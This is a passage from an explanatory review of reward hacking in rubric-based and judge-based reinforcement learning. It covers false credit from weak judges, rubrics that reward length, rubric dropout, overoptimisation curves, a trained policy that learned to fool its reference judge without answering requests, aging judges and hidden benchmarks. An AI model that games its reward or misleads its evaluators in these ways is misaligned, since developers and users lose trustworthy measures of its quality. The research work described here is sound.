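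HealthBench gave a similar result with different questions and a different grader. Under the weak judge, the medical policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 over the second half of the run. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the gain, though the scores they list give about 19%. The policy still ended better than it started, at least by HealthBench's criteria. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

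The panel is an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its judgments with those of medical and scientific experts on other answers, and its members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement. The strong training judge did equally well, and the weak one scored about 75. The study also had only one run for each setting.

### How judges misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and had GPT-5.4 explain what went wrong in each. They sorted the explanations into three kinds of misreading, all common.

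In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole. If a rubric requires three symptoms, for example, the judge might accept two. In another 34.6%, it treated something unstated as stated. In Fan and Yoon's example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The policy only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

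The remaining 29.4% were failures of precision, where the judge accepted a related idea or a general remark on the right topic. For example, one criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and a judge would make this mistake by crediting a vague sentence about changes in the blood.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of errors, and that mix barely changed during training. This suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

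Fan and Yoon tested the second kind of error more directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that justified the credit, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have missed some of the text it was meant to delete, but it would have had to miss a lot to explain rates this high. When Fan and Yoon used these two judges to train a policy, its reward rose while its score from a panel of stronger judges fell.

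Policies don't find every weakness in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that policies in an experiment of this kind took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six planted biases and never exploited two others. The review also describes a case where hacking continued despite better training judges, because the policy learned to write answers that fooled the reference judge too.

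### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

Strong judges are expensive to run on every answer, so developers may want to use cheaper ones. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) suggest that this does little harm. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with a range of judges, and had three frontier models score the results. The open model Gemma 4 26B cost about 1% as much as the frontier graders, and policies trained with it averaged 1 point below the best. Policies trained with a still cheaper judge averaged 2.7 points below the best.

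A judge's agreement with the frontier graders was a useful but unreliable guide to how well it would work in training. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but on one set of medical questions, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.37 and the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. Training with one very weak judge made the smallest policy worse.

These results are easier to reconcile with Mahmoud and colleagues' than the title suggests. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a cheap judge from 2026 can be much more accurate. GRPO also compares answers within a group, so an error that affects them all equally cancels out. A judge's overall error rate can therefore exaggerate the harm. But Plesner and colleagues measured success with rubrics of the same type, so their experiment couldn't detect damage to qualities that the rubrics leave out.

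### A stopping signal without a second judge

In the weak-judge runs, the reward gave no hint that training should stop, because it was still at or near its highest at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign than a panel, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers. They then compare the probability that the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric in view:

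$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric, $o$ is an answer written with the rubric in view, and $|o|$ is the answer's length in tokens (the pieces of text the model works with). The gap is normally negative. As it rises toward zero, the policy without the rubric behaves more like the policy with it.

This is informative because the policy can already satisfy the criteria fairly well when it sees them. In the weak medical run, its answers scored about 0.81 with the panel when the policy had the rubric and never more than 0.38 when it didn't. Training partly teaches the policy to do unprompted what it can already do when it sees the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other, so a developer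 who stopped training when the gap peaked would have lost very little.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric doesn't cover that answer's flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore distinguish between the judge's errors and the rubric's omissions. They gave different judges the same rubric to find the judges' errors. To find omissions, they asked the same three frontier models to compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

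In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. It also rated both models from 1 to 7 on separate qualities:

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
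| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The self-internalization gap did not signal this problem. It kept narrowing until the end of the run, as expected of a measure that treats answers written to fit the rubric as the ideal.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other undesirable content. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters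 to 5,778.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric that shows how this can happen. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of the 16 criteria rewards a brief, direct statement of the age range. Others reward a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", and using each of two technical names for the injury at least twice. A parent would want the brief statement, but a policy can score far higher by writing an essay.

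The evidence for this explanation is correlational. When the policy met more of the content criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The *proportion* of claims that were false hardly changed with the content score, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. The study did not include the obvious test, which would be to retrain the policy on rubrics that give more weight to avoiding errors.

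Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. They collected 12,147 cases from training in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost to a lower-scoring answer when a judge compared the two without the rubric. About a third of these top-scoring answers contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. One was a report on entering a new market that treated the whole market as the company's own revenue, yet it scored 0.68 against 0.32 for the better report. Ambiguous wording in the rubric explained 29% of the cases, and the lack of a requirement for useful content explained at most 1%. These rubrics were also written by language models. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the cases.

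The 78.4% warrants some caution because it depends partly on the panel's instructions. The panel had no rubric for the particular question, but it was told to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. A judge who valued thoroughness more would rate the trained model higher. The result was also much closer on HealthBench's questions, where the panel preferred the original model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. These smaller effects probably have more to do with the questions than with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which is the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues give. The policy never trained on those rubrics, and the panel didn't see them when it gave these ratings.

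Replacing the weak judge with the strong one also reduced the loss in overall quality. The overall rating still fell, but by 0.95 instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

Some of the RubricHub rubrics include a general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements." Adding one to every rubric would fix the omission, but the judge would then have to know whether each statement is true. The judge can get this wrong, since it is harder than checking whether a topic appears.

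Length is easier to penalise. HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 tasks written by physicians, deducts 1.47 percentage points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. At that rate, the added length of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers would have lowered their score by nearly 11 points. A penalty like this discourages padding but not short, wrong answers.

### Rubric dropout

One response to these problems is to rewrite the rubrics as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler method, *rubric dropout*, which keeps every criterion as written. At each training step, it excludes a new random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, from the reward calculation, but always keeps at least three. The same criteria are excluded for every answer to a prompt, so the answers can still be compared fairly.

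If dropout removes the question about duration from the chest-pain rubric, the first answer earns all 9 remaining points, and a judge's false credit for that question no longer affects the score. But dropout also removes the credit earned by an answer that does include the question, so it isn't obvious why dropout should help.

Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how much noise each answer's reward contains. Let $\delta_k$ be the judge's verdict on criterion $k$ for one answer, minus the average verdict for the group. If $f$ is the probability of dropping each criterion, the answer's total advantage $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$ becomes a random quantity $\tilde{u}$ with

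$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{u}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde{u}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

On average, dropout only shrinks the advantage, and GRPO's later rescaling cancels that out. Dropout adds the most noise when an answer's lead comes mostly from one heavily weighted criterion, and little when the answer is slightly better on many criteria. A trick that satisfies a single criterion should therefore be harder to learn than a general improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as an unproven intuition.

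They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, marked the models' answers to questions from outside the training set. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges could explain a gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

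Dropout slowed the decline. These are Sonnet's average scores between steps 400 and 600, on HealthBench's hard questions for medicine and on a benchmark called ResearchQA for science:

| Policy size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
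| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Almost every figure comes from a single run. The exception is the largest medical gain, from 23.2 to 26.2, for the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout. When Yang and colleagues ran that setting again, it scored 23.1, which is no gain. The 7-point improvement in science is less likely to be due to chance because it is larger, but that run should be repeated too.

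Many rubrics state the same requirement in several ways, which weakens dropout. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues tried *block dropout*, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes whole groups. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons. But the 2.8-point gain again comes from the medical policy with 4 billion parameters, where ordinary dropout had been 1.1 points ahead in an earlier pair of runs.

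Even with dropout, scores fell after their peak. The large science policy lost 16.4 points from its best score with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without. GPT-4o-mini also still gave credit that Sonnet rejected, for 37.2% of criteria in medicine and 29.5% in science, down from 40.4% and 37.3%. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so dropout is more useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop training. A developer who does know could get most of the benefit by ending the ordinary run early.

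Dropout removes criteria at random, so it can't add one that the rubric lacks. Both outside benchmarks also use rubrics, so Yang and colleagues' results don't show whether dropout reduces the kind of harm that Mahmoud and colleagues found only when they removed the rubric.

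## Reward models and judges trained once on past judgements

A rubric covers only what its author thought to include. Raters who compare two whole answers can respond to anything they notice, including faults that nobody would have listed in advance, and a reward model trained on their choices may learn to recognise some of these qualities. Developers usually freeze the reward model before they train a policy with it. The policy then keeps learning to write new kinds of answers, but the reward model's knowledge of good and bad answers still comes only from the ones those raters saw.

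### Fitting scores to choices

A reward model is usually a language model with a changed final layer, so that it returns a number instead of text. The formula for a rater's likely choice comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a method from the 1950s for turning the results of pairwise contests into ratings. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

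where the average runs over all the pairs of chosen and rejected answers in the training data.

If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss for that pair is only 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is 2.13. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

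The reward model's training loss covers only the answers in the training pairs. The model still scores other answers, using whatever features helped it predict the raters' choices.

### Why the errors grow

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss two ways in which a reward model's score can mislead. The milder one is noise. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality $X$ plus independent random error $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

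$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the error in a score varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Choosing answers by score therefore improves quality half as much as it seems to, but with this kind of noise, more selection still leads to better answers.

For quality to fall while the score rises, the link between them has to change. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. In the training pairs, longer answers may always have been better, so the reward model learns that length is good. The policy then learns to write longer answers than any rater saw, and at some point the extra length stops helping. The reward model can't learn this because its training data has no examples of it. The policy also moves towards whatever gets high scores, including answers that the reward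 model overrates, rather than exploring unfamiliar answers at random.

### The overoptimisation curves

To measure the effect, researchers need to know the true quality of many thousands of answers, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead simulated the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

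They applied the pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other way was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved from where it started with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers and is zero if the policies are identical. Its square root is the distance $d$. For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence directly:

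$$d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 4 answers gives $d \approx 0.8$, and picking the best of 1,000 gives $d \approx 2.4$. The true reward, measured from the starting policy's average, closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ set the early gains, and $\beta$ and $\beta'$ set how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. For best-of-n with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the true reward is $d - 0.1d^2$. Its slope is $1 - 0.2d$, so it peaks at $d = 5$ with a value of 2.5. By $d = 10$ it has returned to zero, which is no better than without selection. These values are only for illustration. Picking the best of 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a distance of only about 3.2.

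The curve for reinforcement learning peaks when $\log d = \alpha'/\beta' - 1$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With $\alpha' = 1$ and $\beta' = 0.5$, it peaks near $d = 2.7$ and returns to zero near $d = 7.4$. Distances for the two methods aren't comparable because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. It has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small changes.

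Bigger reward models were harder to exploit, with $\beta$ falling smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at about the same distance.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy made training settle closer to that policy, but it did not raise the true reward at any given distance. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

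Replacing the reward model during training should help more. If developers divide the same total distance into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra true reward of $\beta' d \log k$. Four stages would add about $1.4\,\beta' d$. The gain comes from keeping the policy close to answers that the current reward model was trained on. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

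The experiment measures how well one reward model stands in for another, so it can't detect the raters' own errors. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters rewarded what they could see, and no amount of extra data from them would have fixed the problem. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for policies capable of actively manipulating the evaluator, which they thought the GPT-3 models were too weak to do.

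### A policy that fools the reference evaluator

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models. Their reference evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, which was also the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments. It scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then trained small Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of its verdicts.

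Liu and colleagues trained plain judges to give a score straight away and reasoning judges to write out their thinking first. The reasoning judges learned by imitating the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had produced for its own verdicts, and were then trained with a reward for getting close to its scores. The researchers then trained three small policies against the frozen judges for up to 1,200 steps, which took about five days per run, and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

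Policies trained with the plain judges followed the earlier pattern. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but neither judge size nor a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented the collapse.

The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose quickly to very high levels. By the usual standard, that a gain is real if a stronger evaluator confirms it, these were the best policies in the study.

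Liu and colleagues then read about a hundred answers from one of these policies, which they had trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It had learned to write text that didn't do what the user had asked but consistently misled the judge, gpt-oss-120b, into giving it a high mark. The problem had appeared in early trials, so the judge's instructions already contained safeguards against such answers. Rewriting the instructions several more times to target this pattern didn't help.

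The same policy also did well in creative writing on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Against the creative-writing baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy won 89.6% of the time, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) but behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, where the baseline is o3-mini, it won only 39.1%. A version trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers won 86.2% on the hard prompts and 90.8% in creative writing.

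The trick transferred less well for the two policies trained from Qwen models, which scored lower on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in the starting models. Judges newer than GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, which both date from 2025, may be harder to fool. But the Llama model was far weaker than either of those judges, so a policy evidently doesn't need to be more capable than its judge to find a weakness in it.

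### Why agreement was a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues had tested how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 ordinary answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 100 here for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The results give little idea of what happened next:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b scored the trained policies |
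|---|---|---|
| Plain, 14 billion | 87.8 | Collapse |
| Plain, 14 billion, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Collapse |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | Very high |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | Very high |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, without the imitation stage | 85.1 | Collapse |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Collapse |

The plain judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the reference more often than the reasoning judge with 4 billion, but only the policies trained with the plain judge collapsed. Adding rubrics gave the plain judge the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still collapsed.

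The agreement test used answers from the same collection as the judges' training data. It measured average accuracy on the kinds of answers that models normally write, but a policy under training soon stops writing those. Two judges can agree about nearly every ordinary answer and still have quite different weaknesses on other answers. Training pushes the policy toward answers that exploit these weaknesses, even if such answers are rare in the test.

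The table also suggests why only some failures were visible. Without the imitation stage, even the reasoning judges produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored low. A judge that has copied the reference's reasoning probably misses some of the same flaws, so a policy that exploits the judge is more likely to exploit the reference too. Liu and colleagues show that imitation mattered, but not that it worked this way. If it did, making a training judge more like the reference makes the reference less useful as a check.

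So a stronger judge is better at revealing problems than at confirming improvement. If its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, something has gone wrong. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that the two judges share. Choosing a reference judge from another company helps only if its weaknesses are different, and GPT-4.1's were too similar to help. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models and checked it against human experts, but on other answers, so this was also a static test. Nothing suggests that a policy fooled their panel, but the test couldn't have ruled it out.

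People discovered the problem in Liu and colleagues' study by reading the answers. Reading would catch subtle medical errors less reliably than answers that plainly ignore the request, but it takes little time compared with five days of training. A sudden jump in the reference's scores late in a run would also be a good reason to read the answers. A short trial run could miss the problem, since anyone who stopped at step 500 would have seen only slow, reassuring progress.

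Better judges at least delayed reward hacking or changed its form. But a reasoning judge needs at least as much computing power as the policy, because it has to reason about every answer the policy writes. Cutting its reasoning from an average of 982 tokens to 43 lowered its agreement with the reference from 89.3 to 79.9 and brought back severe reward hacking.

### How trained judges age

A frozen judge can also become less accurate when nobody trains a policy against it, because developers release new models whose answers it has never seen. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions that have known answers. Most of its results come from a set of 40,000 competition-style maths problems. A judge sees two solutions by the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and has to pick the correct one.

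The researchers divided the models that wrote the solutions into a weak group, standing in for older models, and a strong group, standing in for newer ones. The weak group solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the strong group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, by each of three common methods, for nine combinations.

All nine judges that Singh and colleagues trained on older models' solutions did worse on newer models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points and by 3.6 on average. Most of this loss seems to come from the judges' unfamiliarity with newer solutions rather than from strong models' mistakes being harder to spot. When the researchers trained the judges on newer solutions instead, eight of the nine did better on newer solutions than on older ones.

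Retraining judges on newer solutions improved their accuracy on those solutions in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by about 4 on average. On older solutions, the retrained judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on those older solutions, with an average loss of about 1 point. Singh and colleagues conclude that a retrained judge can replace an old one with minimal loss.

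A company that compares this year's verdicts with last year's cares about drift as well as accuracy. Two judges can both be right 70% of the time but on different cases. Average accuracy could change by only 1 point even if many verdicts were reversed, because the reversals can cancel out. The published averages don't show how many there were.

Developers can continue training the old judge on newer solutions instead of retraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this on the maths problems with one of the three methods. Retraining from scratch had raised the three judges' scores on newer solutions by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points. After continued training, the old judges were 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points behind the retrained ones, recovering about half the benefit in one case and most or all of it in the others. On older solutions, two of the three did slightly better than the judges trained from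 scratch and one did worse. Continued training looks like a reasonable compromise, although three judges are a small sample.

New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. Singh and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on fresh solutions to problems from its training set with its accuracy on problems it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons. The average drop across all 18 was 4.9 points, and the largest was 10.2. The largest judge lost the most, possibly because it had partly memorised the answers to the training problems and could recognise a correct solution without following the argument. A developer who tests a judge on familiar questions will overestimate how well it handles new ones.

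The labels "older" and "newer" are loose, since the weak group includes a model from October 2024 and the strong group includes two from September 2024. The experiment is more about strength than age. It also measures only static accuracy, so a refreshed judge that has regained 4 points may still be easy to exploit in training, as Liu and colleagues' plain judges were.

### Whether a newer model is a better judge

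Retraining a judge requires new verdicts that somebody trusts, which are available in mathematics but not in many other subjects. Developers might hope to avoid this problem by using the latest general-purpose model as the judge, assuming that a more capable model has better judgement.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

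The task is hard for people too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate agreement at 77%.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The other 18 models weren't clearly better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest systems at practical tasks. The lowest score was about 41%.

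With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models. Even Fable 5's lead may be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance of at least one getting 60% right. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence of real skill. The results show no sign that newer models judge better, but they are too noisy to rule out a modest improvement.

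Some of the errors look systematic. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Since it averaged 60% overall, it must have got only about a quarter right on the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Under the rubric, judges should not focus on how well a proposal answers its question, but the models apparently did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Many models also changed their verdicts when the two proposals swapped places.

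The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague. The answers counted as correct are also only opinions, since nobody carried out the research to see which proposals would have worked. A model could therefore disagree with the researchers and judge the proposals better, although scores this close to chance give little reason to think so.

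Baig and colleagues also gave the models some of the researchers' earlier verdicts as examples. This helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The models' written explanations suggest that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as relying on which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

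## A mathematical model of published, hidden and corrected task lists

The people who build an evaluator, whether it is a list of tests or a trained judge, know only some of the qualities that matter. To study what they can do about the rest, *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models evaluation as a game between an organisation that runs a benchmark and a company that trains a model to score well on it. The paper mainly recommends keeping the tasks secret, because a company that can't tell what is on the test has a reason to prepare for more than the test contains. The tasks become less secret with use, so the organisation also has to keep finding and filling gaps in its list.

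### What each side knows and wants

In this game, "the evaluator" means the organisation, not its scoring procedure. A task can be a single question or a whole benchmark. Many tasks matter to society, and the evaluator knows only some of them. The developer also knows only some, perhaps different ones, since AI companies build their own private tests. There may be tasks that neither side has thought of.

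The evaluator first announces how it will pick tasks and turn the results into a score. The developer then chooses a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. The developer cares only about that score. The evaluator wants a model that does well on everything that matters, including tasks the evaluator cannot test.

In symbols, $F$ is the set of all tasks that matter, $f(\theta)$ is the score of model $\theta$ on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ is the task's importance, for example its share of real use. The importances add up to 1. If the evaluator draws a set of tasks $S$ and averages the results, the payoffs are

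$$\text{developer: } \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in S} f(\theta), \qquad \text{evaluator: } u(\theta)=\sum_{f\in F}\mu(f)\,f(\theta)$$

In the game, training for a task improves the model's actual ability to do it, and there is no cheating. Contamination of the kind that affected SWE-bench Verified would be a further problem.

### Why a published list can leave a gap

Suppose the evaluator publishes a fixed list that may be missing some tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such list, and any scoring rule that doesn't rate all models equally, there is some possible set of missing tasks and importances for which the top-scoring model is not the best for society.

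The proof constructs such a case from any model that does not get the top score on the published list. It adds an unlisted task on which this model is better than all others. If its lead on that task is large enough, it is the best model overall, but the developer has no reason to build it. Where scores can't exceed 100%, making the unlisted task important enough has the same effect.

This claim is about worst cases, so some published lists may not misdirect training, and those that do may cause little damage. If training for the listed tasks also improves the unlisted ones, the developer may build the best model anyway. This may happen fairly often, since *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) cites evidence that one general capability often dominates language models' results across benchmarks. It is less likely for qualities that can get worse as others improve. Mahmoud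 and colleagues' medical model, for example, became less accurate and less concise as its answers became more complete.

### Drawing tasks from a hidden list

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random after the developer has chosen a model. The developer doesn't know the list, so it has to guess which tasks are likely. If it assigns probability $p(f)$ to task $f$, its expected score is the average of $f(\theta)$ weighted by $p$, and it picks the model $\theta$ that maximizes this average.

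Suppose a coding assistant needs three equally important skills: writing correct code, fast code and secure code. The squares of the three skill levels can't add up to more than 1, so more of one skill means less of another. The developer does best by making each skill proportional to the weight it expects that skill to have in the test. The evaluator has tests for correctness and speed but has never thought of security.

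| What the developer expects | Correctness | Speed | Security | Average over the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published list, half correctness and half speed | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 |
| A hidden list, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| All three skills equally | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The hidden list produces a more secure assistant because the developer mistakenly assigns a 20% chance to a security test that doesn't exist.

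Truong and colleagues also bound how much quality society loses when the developer's expectations are wrong. If $\theta^M$ is the developer's choice, then

$$\max_\theta u(\theta)-u(\theta^M)\;\le\;4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,p),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\mu,p)=\tfrac12\sum_f|\mu(f)-p(f)|$$

where $B$ is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. When $\mu$ and $p$ are close, switching from one set of weights to the other changes any model's average only slightly. The developer's model is the best under $p$, so under $\mu$ it can trail the best model by at most two such changes. In the example the distance is 0.13 and the bound is 0.53, about 25 times the actual loss of 0.02. Once the distance exceeds 0.25 the bound is no use at all, because the loss can never be larger than $B$.

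The comparison between published and hidden lists is a little unfair, because the theorem on published lists considers the worst case, while the theorem on hidden lists is reassuring only if the developer's expectations are good. A developer that had never thought of security would ignore it under either system. Hiding the list helps only if the developer suspects that it contains more than it does. It can even do harm if the published list would have alerted the developer to a quality it had overlooked.

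*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a related paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so, as the SAT, a US university admissions test, does. This would help outsiders trust a benchmark whose owner might also sell services to the companies it grades. But the more precisely an evaluator describes its test, the less it gains from keeping the questions secret. If it announces that it tests correctness and speed, for example, the developer learns that it can ignore security.

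### How repeated use leaks the list

In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator draws $k$ tasks in each round and the developer sees them. This is realistic for commercial models that run on the developer's servers, since the evaluator has to send every task there.

Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with expectations that match $\mu$ and revises them as tasks appear. After $t$ rounds, its expectations are a mixture of what it has seen, $\hat p_t$, and what it first believed:

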